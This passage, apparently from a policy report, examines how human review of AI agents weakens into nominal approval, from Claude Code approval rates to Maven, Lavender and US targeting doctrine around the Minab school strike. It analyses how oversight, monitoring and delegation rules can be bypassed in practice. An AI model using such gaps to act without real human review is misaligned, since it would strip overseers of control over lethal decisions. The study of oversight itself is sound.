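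Frequent requests made approval nominal, a test showed that approval was a weak safeguard, and Anthropic then cited that result to argue for formal delegation. The same sequence could occur in a military headquarters. A commander who learned that officers caught one bad nomination in seven could give them more time or remove them from the process. Anthropic's figures would support removing them if an automated check worked as well on nominations, which nobody has shown.

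### Have people stopped checking, or do they check differently?

Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, so it argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action. A less comforting interpretation is that people get used to the agent and stop checking its work.

There is decent evidence that people still make the larger decisions. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to take a step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, attributes to users about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Users who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. So letting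 the agent do more between instructions can be a sign of competence.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. An average instruction sets off about ten actions, so experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, break in about once every 110 actions, and newer users about once every 200. Many interruptions aren't corrections. In Anthropic's sample, users gave missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions, and in another 17% they broke in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The published reasons aren't broken down by experience, and new users may also be attempting easier tasks.

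Interventions can also fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, they fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, so a person's involvement depended partly on the model detecting when it was uncertain. Davidovic's objection to letting a language model decide when to consult a commander applies here too.

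People probably examine an agent's plans but pay little attention to its individual steps. It is still unknown whether watching an agent and interrupting it catches the mistakes that step-by-step approval misses.

A fair test would plant the same dangerous actions in sessions where people approve every step and in sessions where they watch and can interrupt, then count how many of those actions people stopped before they took effect. Experienced users who watch should catch at least as many as those who approve if oversight has only changed form, but fewer, despite interrupting more often, if they have stopped checking. Logs of whether a reviewer opened the changed files, and for how long, would help researchers tell whether people checked the work they silently approved.

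Anthropic's published comparisons don't settle this. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison doesn't cover review by a person who watches the agent and interrupts it.

What counts as a step matters a great deal in a headquarters. A programmer can usually approve a plan and let the agent choose the commands without giving up much control. But a commander who approved a campaign plan and left the target nominations to the agent as steps within it would hand over most of the decisions that international proposals on military AI are trying to keep with people.

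### How far a headquarters resembles a software company

Programmers can run code before they release it and undo many mistakes afterwards. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A strike can never be undone, so officers have a much better reason to insist on review than programmers do. Anthropic also expects trust to grow more slowly in fields where checking an agent's work takes expert effort.

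Testing also affects what can replace the human reviewer. An automated code reviewer works alongside tests that the program either passes or fails. If an army used a second model to check an agent's assessment of an enemy brigade, both models might rely on the same misleading report and produce the same error. The software company could also check that its rate of reversals had stayed flat. A headquarters would often have no equivalent figure, and might not learn for months that a target was wrong.

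These differences suggest that military review should hold up better, but the difference in deadlines suggests the opposite. No enemy was exploiting the software company's delays, and its managers could have extended the target or let the queue grow. Human review still weakened within months. A fires cell chasing a mobile launcher has less freedom to wait. But the company could relax its review because its mistakes had minor consequences, so its record shows how a surge in volume can overwhelm reviewers but is much weaker evidence of how many errors a commander would tolerate.

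Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The true figures are probably lower, because its classifier sometimes detected involvement where there was none. The drop is worrying for staff work, which tends to be complex. Approving every action becomes less practical as the number of actions grows, and an agent preparing an operations order would take a great many.

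### A review step kept by rule

Armed forces can forbid changes that a company would leave to its staff. The Department of War (DoW) has done this for some of its own software. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. It treats all AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires the same or similar review and testing as for handwritten code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, points out that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly, because developers remain fully accountable for code they produce with AI.

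The rule is a meaningful barrier to formal delegation. A team that wanted to let software approve a change to a weapon's safety functions would have to request an exception rather than just alter a setting, and somebody would have to answer for the result.

The instruction offers less protection against nominal approval. Its section on AI lists what reviewers must look for, including logical errors and subtle bugs, but sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many changes one person may handle. DoW also tells its organisations to automate as far as possible and to align governance with speed. If AI triples the volume of safety-critical changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, the department could comply on paper while its reviewers did what the software company's reviewers did.

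The requirement for equal treatment could also weaken over time. If a military software team automates its ordinary code review, it could presumably also automate review of AI-generated code that isn't critical to safety or security. And the instruction governs how the department writes software, so it would cover a change to a staff agent's code but not a target nomination the agent produces.

In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, a software lead at the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, says that its teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. This is one official's estimate, and it is not directly comparable with the 97% of requests that Claude Code's users approve, since rejecting a draft is different from refusing a command. But it suggests that reviewers who expect to find faults in work, and have the authority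 to send it back, can keep rejecting it. The rejection rate after the volume of code had doubled would be a more useful figure.

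## Observation of targeting systems used in war

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. Israel has used software to propose targets in Gaza since at least 2021. Both armed forces say their rules require people to select or examine every target, but neither has published records of how long reviewers spent on each one or how many they rejected. The public evidence consists of official statements, second-hand accounts of investigations and interviews with unnamed sources, which deserve different amounts of trust.

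### What Maven does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's map and targeting platform, now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The platform can suggest targets, and after an attack it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

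Most of this doesn't require a language model. The one that Palantir connected to Maven was Anthropic's Claude, which Albergotti (2026) describes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* as scanning and summarising documents. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* described a larger role for Claude. In this account, specialised analysts, with layers of oversight, add buildings to a database of possible targets years in advance. Planners can then use Claude and other tools in Maven to draw up target lists from that database and sort them by distance or probability of destruction. A building in the database may not be reviewed again until someone considers striking it.

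Maven with Claude does some of a staff's work, but it isn't clearly a staff agent. No public account describes Claude carrying out a multi-step targeting task by itself or having write access to a target list.

The best-known figures on how Maven changes a headquarters come from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which tested it in a long series of exercises. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people in the corps could match the targeting output of a cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If one person handled each decision, a staff of 20 would have an average of 72 seconds for each, compared with two hours for a staff of 2,000.

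The comparison covers output but not accuracy. An exercise also leaves out much of what a wartime cell has to do, and the hourly figure was a goal. But if the comparison is roughly right, most of the people who used to handle a target before it reached the commander are no longer there. Many of them were probably copying data between systems, but some could also have noticed that something was wrong.

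### The campaign against Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in a video briefing on 11 March, less than two weeks into the war, that AI tools helped his forces sift vast amounts of data in seconds, the Arms Control Association reports. Department policy requires people to select every target, according to Defense One.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They rely on a newspaper report from the first week of the war. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion, and cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

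"Generate" could mean that Claude found new targets in raw intelligence, or that it picked entries from a database that human analysts had built over many years. The former defence official's description supports the second meaning. So does Albergotti's report that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it already knows. If the second meaning is right, Claude did not decide that a building was military, but it could still have influenced which buildings the United States hit first.

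It is unclear how often commanders approved the targets Claude reportedly suggested. Nobody has published how many suggestions officers turned down, and although the number suggested is close to the number struck, these may not have been the same targets.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer to check each one. According to Albergotti, they would normally have looked over fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day for two days, they would have had about 29 minutes per target, while five reviewers would have had about seven. The actual number of reviewers isn't public. The only reported time is for preparing lists of proposed targets, which took several minutes in Maven instead of hours, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. That figure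 doesn't include the time anyone spent checking the lists.

Nor has the Pentagon identified who approved particular targets. CNN's unnamed sources refer only to "senior commanders".

### The school in Minab

On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll higher, at 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been part of it.

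The Pentagon has published no findings from the investigation into the Iran school strike. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a general from outside Central Command led the investigation and that the findings reached the command in April. In mid-October the Pentagon still said the investigation was continuing. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that officials intended to withhold the report until after the US elections at the earliest. As of early July, Central Command had also not ordered the in-depth review that the Defense Intelligence Agency usually conducts after a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

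Everything known about the American findings therefore comes from anonymous sources. A United Nations fact-finding mission has published its own conclusions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission held that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made a similar criticism in March. These judgments concern whether American forces met a legal duty, and they would apply whether a person or a program had put the school on the list.

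The target database still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, an error that was at least seven years old. Satellite images show a fence between the school and the base by 2016, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

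The military had several chances to notice. The accounts below also draw on the office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), which wrote to the Pentagon about the case, and on *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarizes an earlier CNN report.

| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
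| An analyst's note in 2019 | The analyst logged changes to the site in a system with no link to the main target database | Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times |
| Later revalidations | Reviewers kept confirming the building as a military target | The letter from the office of Senator Tim Kaine |
| Updating records before the war | Analysts started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left many fixed ones unverified | CNN, as summarised by Aydogan |
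| Warnings in the databases | Senior commanders approved strikes despite alerts that the intelligence was out of date | Unnamed sources quoted by Cohen |
| Final look, 24 to 48 hours before | Reviewers could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether they did | Military experts quoted by Albergotti |
| Civilian-harm review | No member of the civilian-harm team looked at the site | Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times |

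Old data is the best-supported cause. The New York Times, Reuters (2026), CNN and Bloomberg each reported it from their own sources, and military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting officials used imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling because an image from 2019 should have shown the football pitch. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported, or the officials did not recognise what they saw.

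Hurry probably contributed to the strike. It may explain why nobody removed the error from the database in February, but it cannot explain how the error got there or why it survived for years in peacetime. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders had set the warnings aside for "expediency", and that this had directly contributed to the strike. The analysts updating old records couldn't finish before the war began, and the school was near the back of their queue. Still, no account gives the time anyone spent on this target, and earlier reviewers with no war to prepare for had also passed it.

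The claim that AI caused the strike combines several claims. One is that software misidentified the school. No source supports this, since the false classification was a human record from years before. Another is that software chose the school for the first day. Officials say staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommendations for that day. These accounts do not establish whether Claude, a simple sorting rule or an officer gave it that priority. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list in any case. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

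Officials involved in the investigation do support the remaining claim, that people trusted the software too much. They told Bloomberg some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both sides could be right. If officers assumed the software was checking the records, and the company assumed the government was, nobody was checking them. But it is not known whether anyone skipped a check of the Minab site for this reason.

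Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because an internet search would have turned up the school. Their point is reasonable, but someone would have had to connect the software to public sources and tell it to search them. His article appeared in March, before the investigators submitted their findings, so it can't rule out the over-reliance that officials later described.

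Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Anthropic likewise relied more on an automated check when paid testers missed dangerous commands. Maven's check supplements human review, so it should make mistakes like this one less likely. But it also gives officers a much better reason to assume that the software has checked the records.

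### Lavender and the Gospel

The most specific claim about review time in any war comes from *'Lavender'*, an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and said it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One of them said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and that he himself added nothing except a stamp of approval.

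According to the investigation, the army allowed officers to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. If that error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been on the list by mistake. Checking that the target was male would have caught very few of these mistakes.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently, under its own directives and international law. This contradicts the officers' accounts of what Lavender is and what the rules required. Neither the denial nor the officers' accounts include any record of how long the examinations took, so the 20-second figure is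 testimony from people who say they did the work, not a measurement.

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and the Israeli military has spoken about it much more openly. In November 2023 it publicised the system as a way to produce targets quickly, and said that a human analyst must reach the same conclusion as the machine. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in an interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but in the 2021 fighting the system produced 100 a day, of which the army attacked half. The army may not have attacked the rest because reviewers rejected weak recommendations, or only because it did not have enough aircraft.

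Neither Lavender nor the Gospel is known to be a language-model agent. Lavender reportedly scored people on features such as their phone and messaging habits, and both systems were in use before armed forces began to adopt language models widely. Their use is much better evidence of how officers treat large numbers of machine proposals than of how a staff agent would perform.

The officer who spent 20 seconds on each check also said he did dozens a day. Sixty checks at that speed would take 20 minutes. He presumably had other duties, and a strike required other steps, such as locating the person and estimating civilian deaths. But if his account is accurate, he could have spent two minutes on each name and finished in two hours. The checks may have been short more because the army required very little of him than because the machine produced names too fast for him to check properly.

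### Whether people can verify targets in time

Witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Defense One had similarly argued in March that the Minab strike showed Maven moving targets along faster than people could validate the steps.

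The critics are right to distinguish approval from verification. An officer can approve an entry on a screen in seconds, but verifying it requires looking for evidence that isn't on the screen, such as a recent satellite image, a local business listing or an analyst's note in another system. Software has greatly shortened approval, but it does much less to speed up verification until someone connects these sources.

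Verification is still possible at this volume. Suppose it takes an analyst two hours to check an old record of a fixed site against new imagery and public sources. A thousand sites would need 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. The two hours is a guess, and the people with the right training may have been busy with missile launchers. But the United States chose the day the war began, and a naval base doesn't move. For targets like the one in Minab, a commander who wanted verification could have waited another week, brought in more analysts or started with a shorter list.

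It would be much harder with a launcher that appears during the fighting. The public evidence from Iran is thinnest on these targets, although many of the roughly 12,000 strikes after the first day were probably aimed at them.

### The tool or the policy

Commanders' decisions about how much to strike and how much harm to accept might explain the weak reviews better than any software does, and the evidence for this is fairly strong.

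American political leaders asked for a very large first day of strikes, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Officials told Bloomberg that the team's exclusion from the planning was both a deliberate choice and a result of the cuts. Hegseth also declared an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", Newswav's *Trump officials scrapped Pentagon blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* reports. None of these choices required Maven. However, a civilian-harm review might also have missed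 the error, as earlier reviewers had.

Abraham's sources said the Israeli army had permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that superiors kept pressing them for more targets. An army that accepts that many civilian deaths has less reason to spend time verifying each target. The Israeli military disputes this account of its rules too.

American forces have made nearly the same mistake without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the CIA had meant to propose a Yugoslav arms agency as a target but got its location wrong, and that the databases used to check the target did not show the embassy at its current address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. As in Minab, the records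 were out of date, several reviews relied on the same records, and a warning did not reach the people who could act on it.

But policy and software are hard to separate. A commander who wanted 1,000 targets on the first day could have asked for them in 2003, but would have needed far more people to prepare the list. Maven lets a commander ask for that many without adding reviewers. The opening of the 2003 invasion ran at somewhat less than half the tempo of the Iran campaign, so the software may not have raised the number of strikes very much. Its larger effect may have been to reduce the number of people who handled each one.

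Most likely, policy set the volume and the tolerance for error, and the tools allowed militaries to reach that volume with fewer checks. If so, the pressure on reviewers in these wars came largely from their own side. In Iran, haste had some military justification because a large surprise attack can prevent retaliation, but the situation was far less urgent than a missile seconds away from a ship.

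### The routes these cases show

No one has shown that any of these cases involved formal delegation to a language model. Both armed forces' stated rules require people to select or examine every target, and even the critics mostly accept that a person approved the strikes. However, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The closest example of delegation is the alleged permission to rely on Lavender's lists. If Abraham's sources are right, officers were under orders that did not require them to check the machine's judgment, and the 20-second look was the only review left.

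Lavender would also be the clearest known case of nominal approval. The approvals in Minab are harder to classify. The commanders lacked a vital fact, but if CNN's sources are right, they had seen warnings that their information was old and had the authority to wait. In that case, they made a real decision to accept the risk of acting on old records. But they probably did not judge this particular building, because the same decision covered many targets. Approving many targets at once can keep a commander from judging each one, even if the commander does not trust the software at all.

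Upstream selection is the route that fits Maven best. Commanders chose from a list that others had assembled and ranked, and the list lacked the one note that might have saved the school. However, the note was missing because of a gap between two databases, not because an agent left it out. Claude's reported part in prioritising about 1,000 targets is the only sign that a language model did any of the selecting in these wars. To judge how much that mattered, investigators would need to compare Claude's ranking with the list that commanders approved, and see which targets Claude had ranked too low for anyone to consider.

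## What doctrine, policy and official audits say

Official texts are good evidence of what an armed force intends and permits, but weak evidence of what its headquarters do. In 1984 the US Army told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode, but in 1991 they were using it in combat. The American texts of 2026 are still worth reading closely because several cite the speed of war as a reason to change what people do.

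### The revised targeting publication

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its publication on joint targeting, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not announce the change, and although the document is unclassified, the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore depend on Bloomberg journalists who reviewed the new one. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a full version of their report.

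A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same publication tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It describes exclusive reliance on AI as a serious moral and legal problem that calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision drew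 on several years of exercises and wargames, and that greater attention to civilian harm was another key change.

These two sides of the text can be reconciled. A commander can be responsible for an action that an agent initiated, just as a ship's captain is responsible for what Phalanx shoots at. Being responsible means having to answer for the result, even if nobody decided on the particular output beforehand.

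The word "initiates" is also ambiguous. It could describe an agent that sends a drone to look at a suspected launcher and leaves the strike to an officer, or one that begins the strike while the officer watches. "Monitoring" might include the power to stop the action, or only a view of it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. There is no public list of critical decisions, and tasking a sensor might not be among them.

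American joint doctrine guides commanders, who may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, and the publication's chapter about the future gives no officer new authority today. The publication also calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Although it offers no evidence that formal delegation in targeting has happened, it strongly suggests that the Pentagon regards such delegation as a real possibility. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, said he could also imagine AI determining which targets to hit, if people were confident it would direct violence only where they intended, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

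### Speed as a policy goal

The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) includes Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". These tasks range from work that takes months to work that takes seconds, but the strategy's summary of the project does not set different levels of human review for them. "Decision support" suggests that a person still decides, as the department promised when it later launched the project.

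Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to define "deployment velocity" metrics for these projects within 30 days and report on them at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Senior officials will quickly notice if deployment slows. There is no public sign of a similar order to report how many errors officers catch, and the trials of planning agents did not report this number either.

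A directive on counter-drone defences, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, puts more direct pressure on reviewers. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main rules. Lawyers should finish weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The memo concerns how fast equipment reaches units and does not change the rules for using it. Drones also leave people very little time to respond. But if a headquarters treated target nominations the same way, an overloaded officer would find it easier to approve a doubtful nomination than to explain a refusal.

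Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command two days later. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in the speech (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command does not exist yet, despite that headline. An internal memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a candidate to lead it and a date of 1 October 2027 for an initial capability (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can probably establish the command under existing law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may require legislation.

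The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, so it is weaker evidence about staff work than its name suggests. It could become more relevant if it also takes charge of the software that assigns tasks to those drones. The CSIS think-tank paper *Defining Autonomy* recommends giving that software to the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group, around which the new command might form.

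### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy in war, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires developers to test a weapon realistically against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Operators need an interface they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

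Under the directive, most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review by three officials, and a substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets requires a new review. Michael Horowitz, a researcher on the nine-country experiment on automation bias, headed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities when the directive was published. He told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

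All of this applies to weapon systems. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The table shows one interpretation of how these definitions apply to staff agents, and Pentagon lawyers might reach different answers.

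| What the agent does | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Chooses a target and fires at it with no operator stepping in | Yes, with senior review unless an exemption applies |
| Sends a firing order to a crew, who carry it out | Unclear, since a person operates the weapon but did not choose the target |
| Nominates a target that an officer approves | Probably not to the agent, and the weapon counts as semi-autonomous |
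| Sends an unarmed drone to investigate something | No for the drone, and probably not for the agent |
| Orders a convoy to take a particular road | Apparently not, since the order involves no weapon |

Target nomination is the clearest example of the problem. Suppose an agent sifts 5,000 sites and shows an officer ten, and the officer approves the top one after three seconds. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, and if it has no autonomous mode, it does not need the senior review. Agents could routinely narrow the choices, and officers could routinely approve targets in name only, without changing the weapon's category.

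The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment for semi-autonomous weapons too, and a strict lawyer could fairly argue that a three-second look falls short of it. But the department has never defined the phrase precisely. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 the American mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. This flexibility lets a commander demand more judgment where a mistake would be serious, but it also makes it very hard to prove that a commander demanded too little.

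CSIS wants to broaden the directive. It argues that the existing test is based on function, so software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike can "select and engage" in the same sense as a drone. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent sits inside a munition or commands one. Under that definition, the directive would probably cover the firing order.

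The change would do less for the others. CSIS's definition would still require that no operator intervene, so it would exclude an agent whose nominations an officer approves with little scrutiny. Elsewhere the paper claims that the change would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That description is much broader than the definition and might include an agent that tells planners whether a strike force has enough fuel. Requiring three senior officials to review every such agent would either stop most of them or turn the senior review into another overloaded queue.

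Just Security favours clarification over redesign. It says that agents that plan and carry out tasks in several steps do not fit clearly into the current categories, and that it is unclear how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group". In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. The same problem would arise if a commander approved a group of air-defence batteries as targets and an agent kept adding sites to it, gradually widening the approval without anyone deciding to do so.

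### An update due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. It may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it. The 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check, so they can only guess at any changes.

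The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. AI systems must also be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That comes close to having a human on the loop. A system could meet this definition without waiting for approval, and perhaps even if the correction came after the harm.

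A less prominent order in the memorandum may matter more for staff agents. It called for a separate policy, also due within 90 days, on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. Under American law, those systems include ones used to command military forces, so the policy could cover an agent that doesn't control weapons. The memorandum also rescinded its Biden-era predecessor and the accompanying guidance. Until a replacement takes effect, staff agents may be subject to fewer general rules than they were in 2025.

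Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing adoption. That is broadly right, though the memorandum also requires testing, reliability and accountability at every level of command. These requirements will restrain a headquarters only if somebody turns them into procedures.

### What the Senate committee proposed

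The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put some of these principles into law through its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would require appropriate levels of human judgment, as the directive does, and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and return to manual control if it fails.

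Two of the committee's other ideas would be more useful in a headquarters. The first would require systems to record the data and logic behind their selection of targets. If those records included the candidates an agent discarded, investigators could directly examine how it narrowed the options before a person saw them. The second would require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss is often a mistake that somebody caught, so a good archive would help to measure what human review prevents. But Liang mentions no limit on how many decisions one person may handle, and it is uncertain whether the draft would cover agents that only plan.

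In its draft, the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons, urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, and supports wider use of agents. The draft would also give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would let it decide how to resolve most of them.

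The provisions do not appear to have become law by early December. In early October, the contents of the final bill were still unclear, and National Law Review noted that a related section on a new robotics command was only in the Senate's version. In a Pentagon memo of 30 November, officials wrote that if Congress did not pass the legislation the command needs, Hegseth could delegate the authorities he already has, Vincent reports.

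### The October audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October about how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. It surveyed ten officials responsible for ten weapons and tools, about 3% of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon has in development. Some of these ten systems identify targets or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results.

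Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The sample is small, the officials were describing their own work, and some projects were at an early stage. An official who reports a risk may be running a more careful project than one who reports none. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for staff agents, because approval would gradually become nominal after deployment, as volume grew, and nobody would detect the change without monitoring.

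The division that helps to teach and manage these principles had permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, or one for every 100 projects, and was unlikely to fill the rest. The ratio exaggerates the division's workload, because it doesn't have to approve each project, but officials told the GAO that more access to such expertise would help them. The Pentagon accepted recommendations to clarify the oversight office's duties and address the shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

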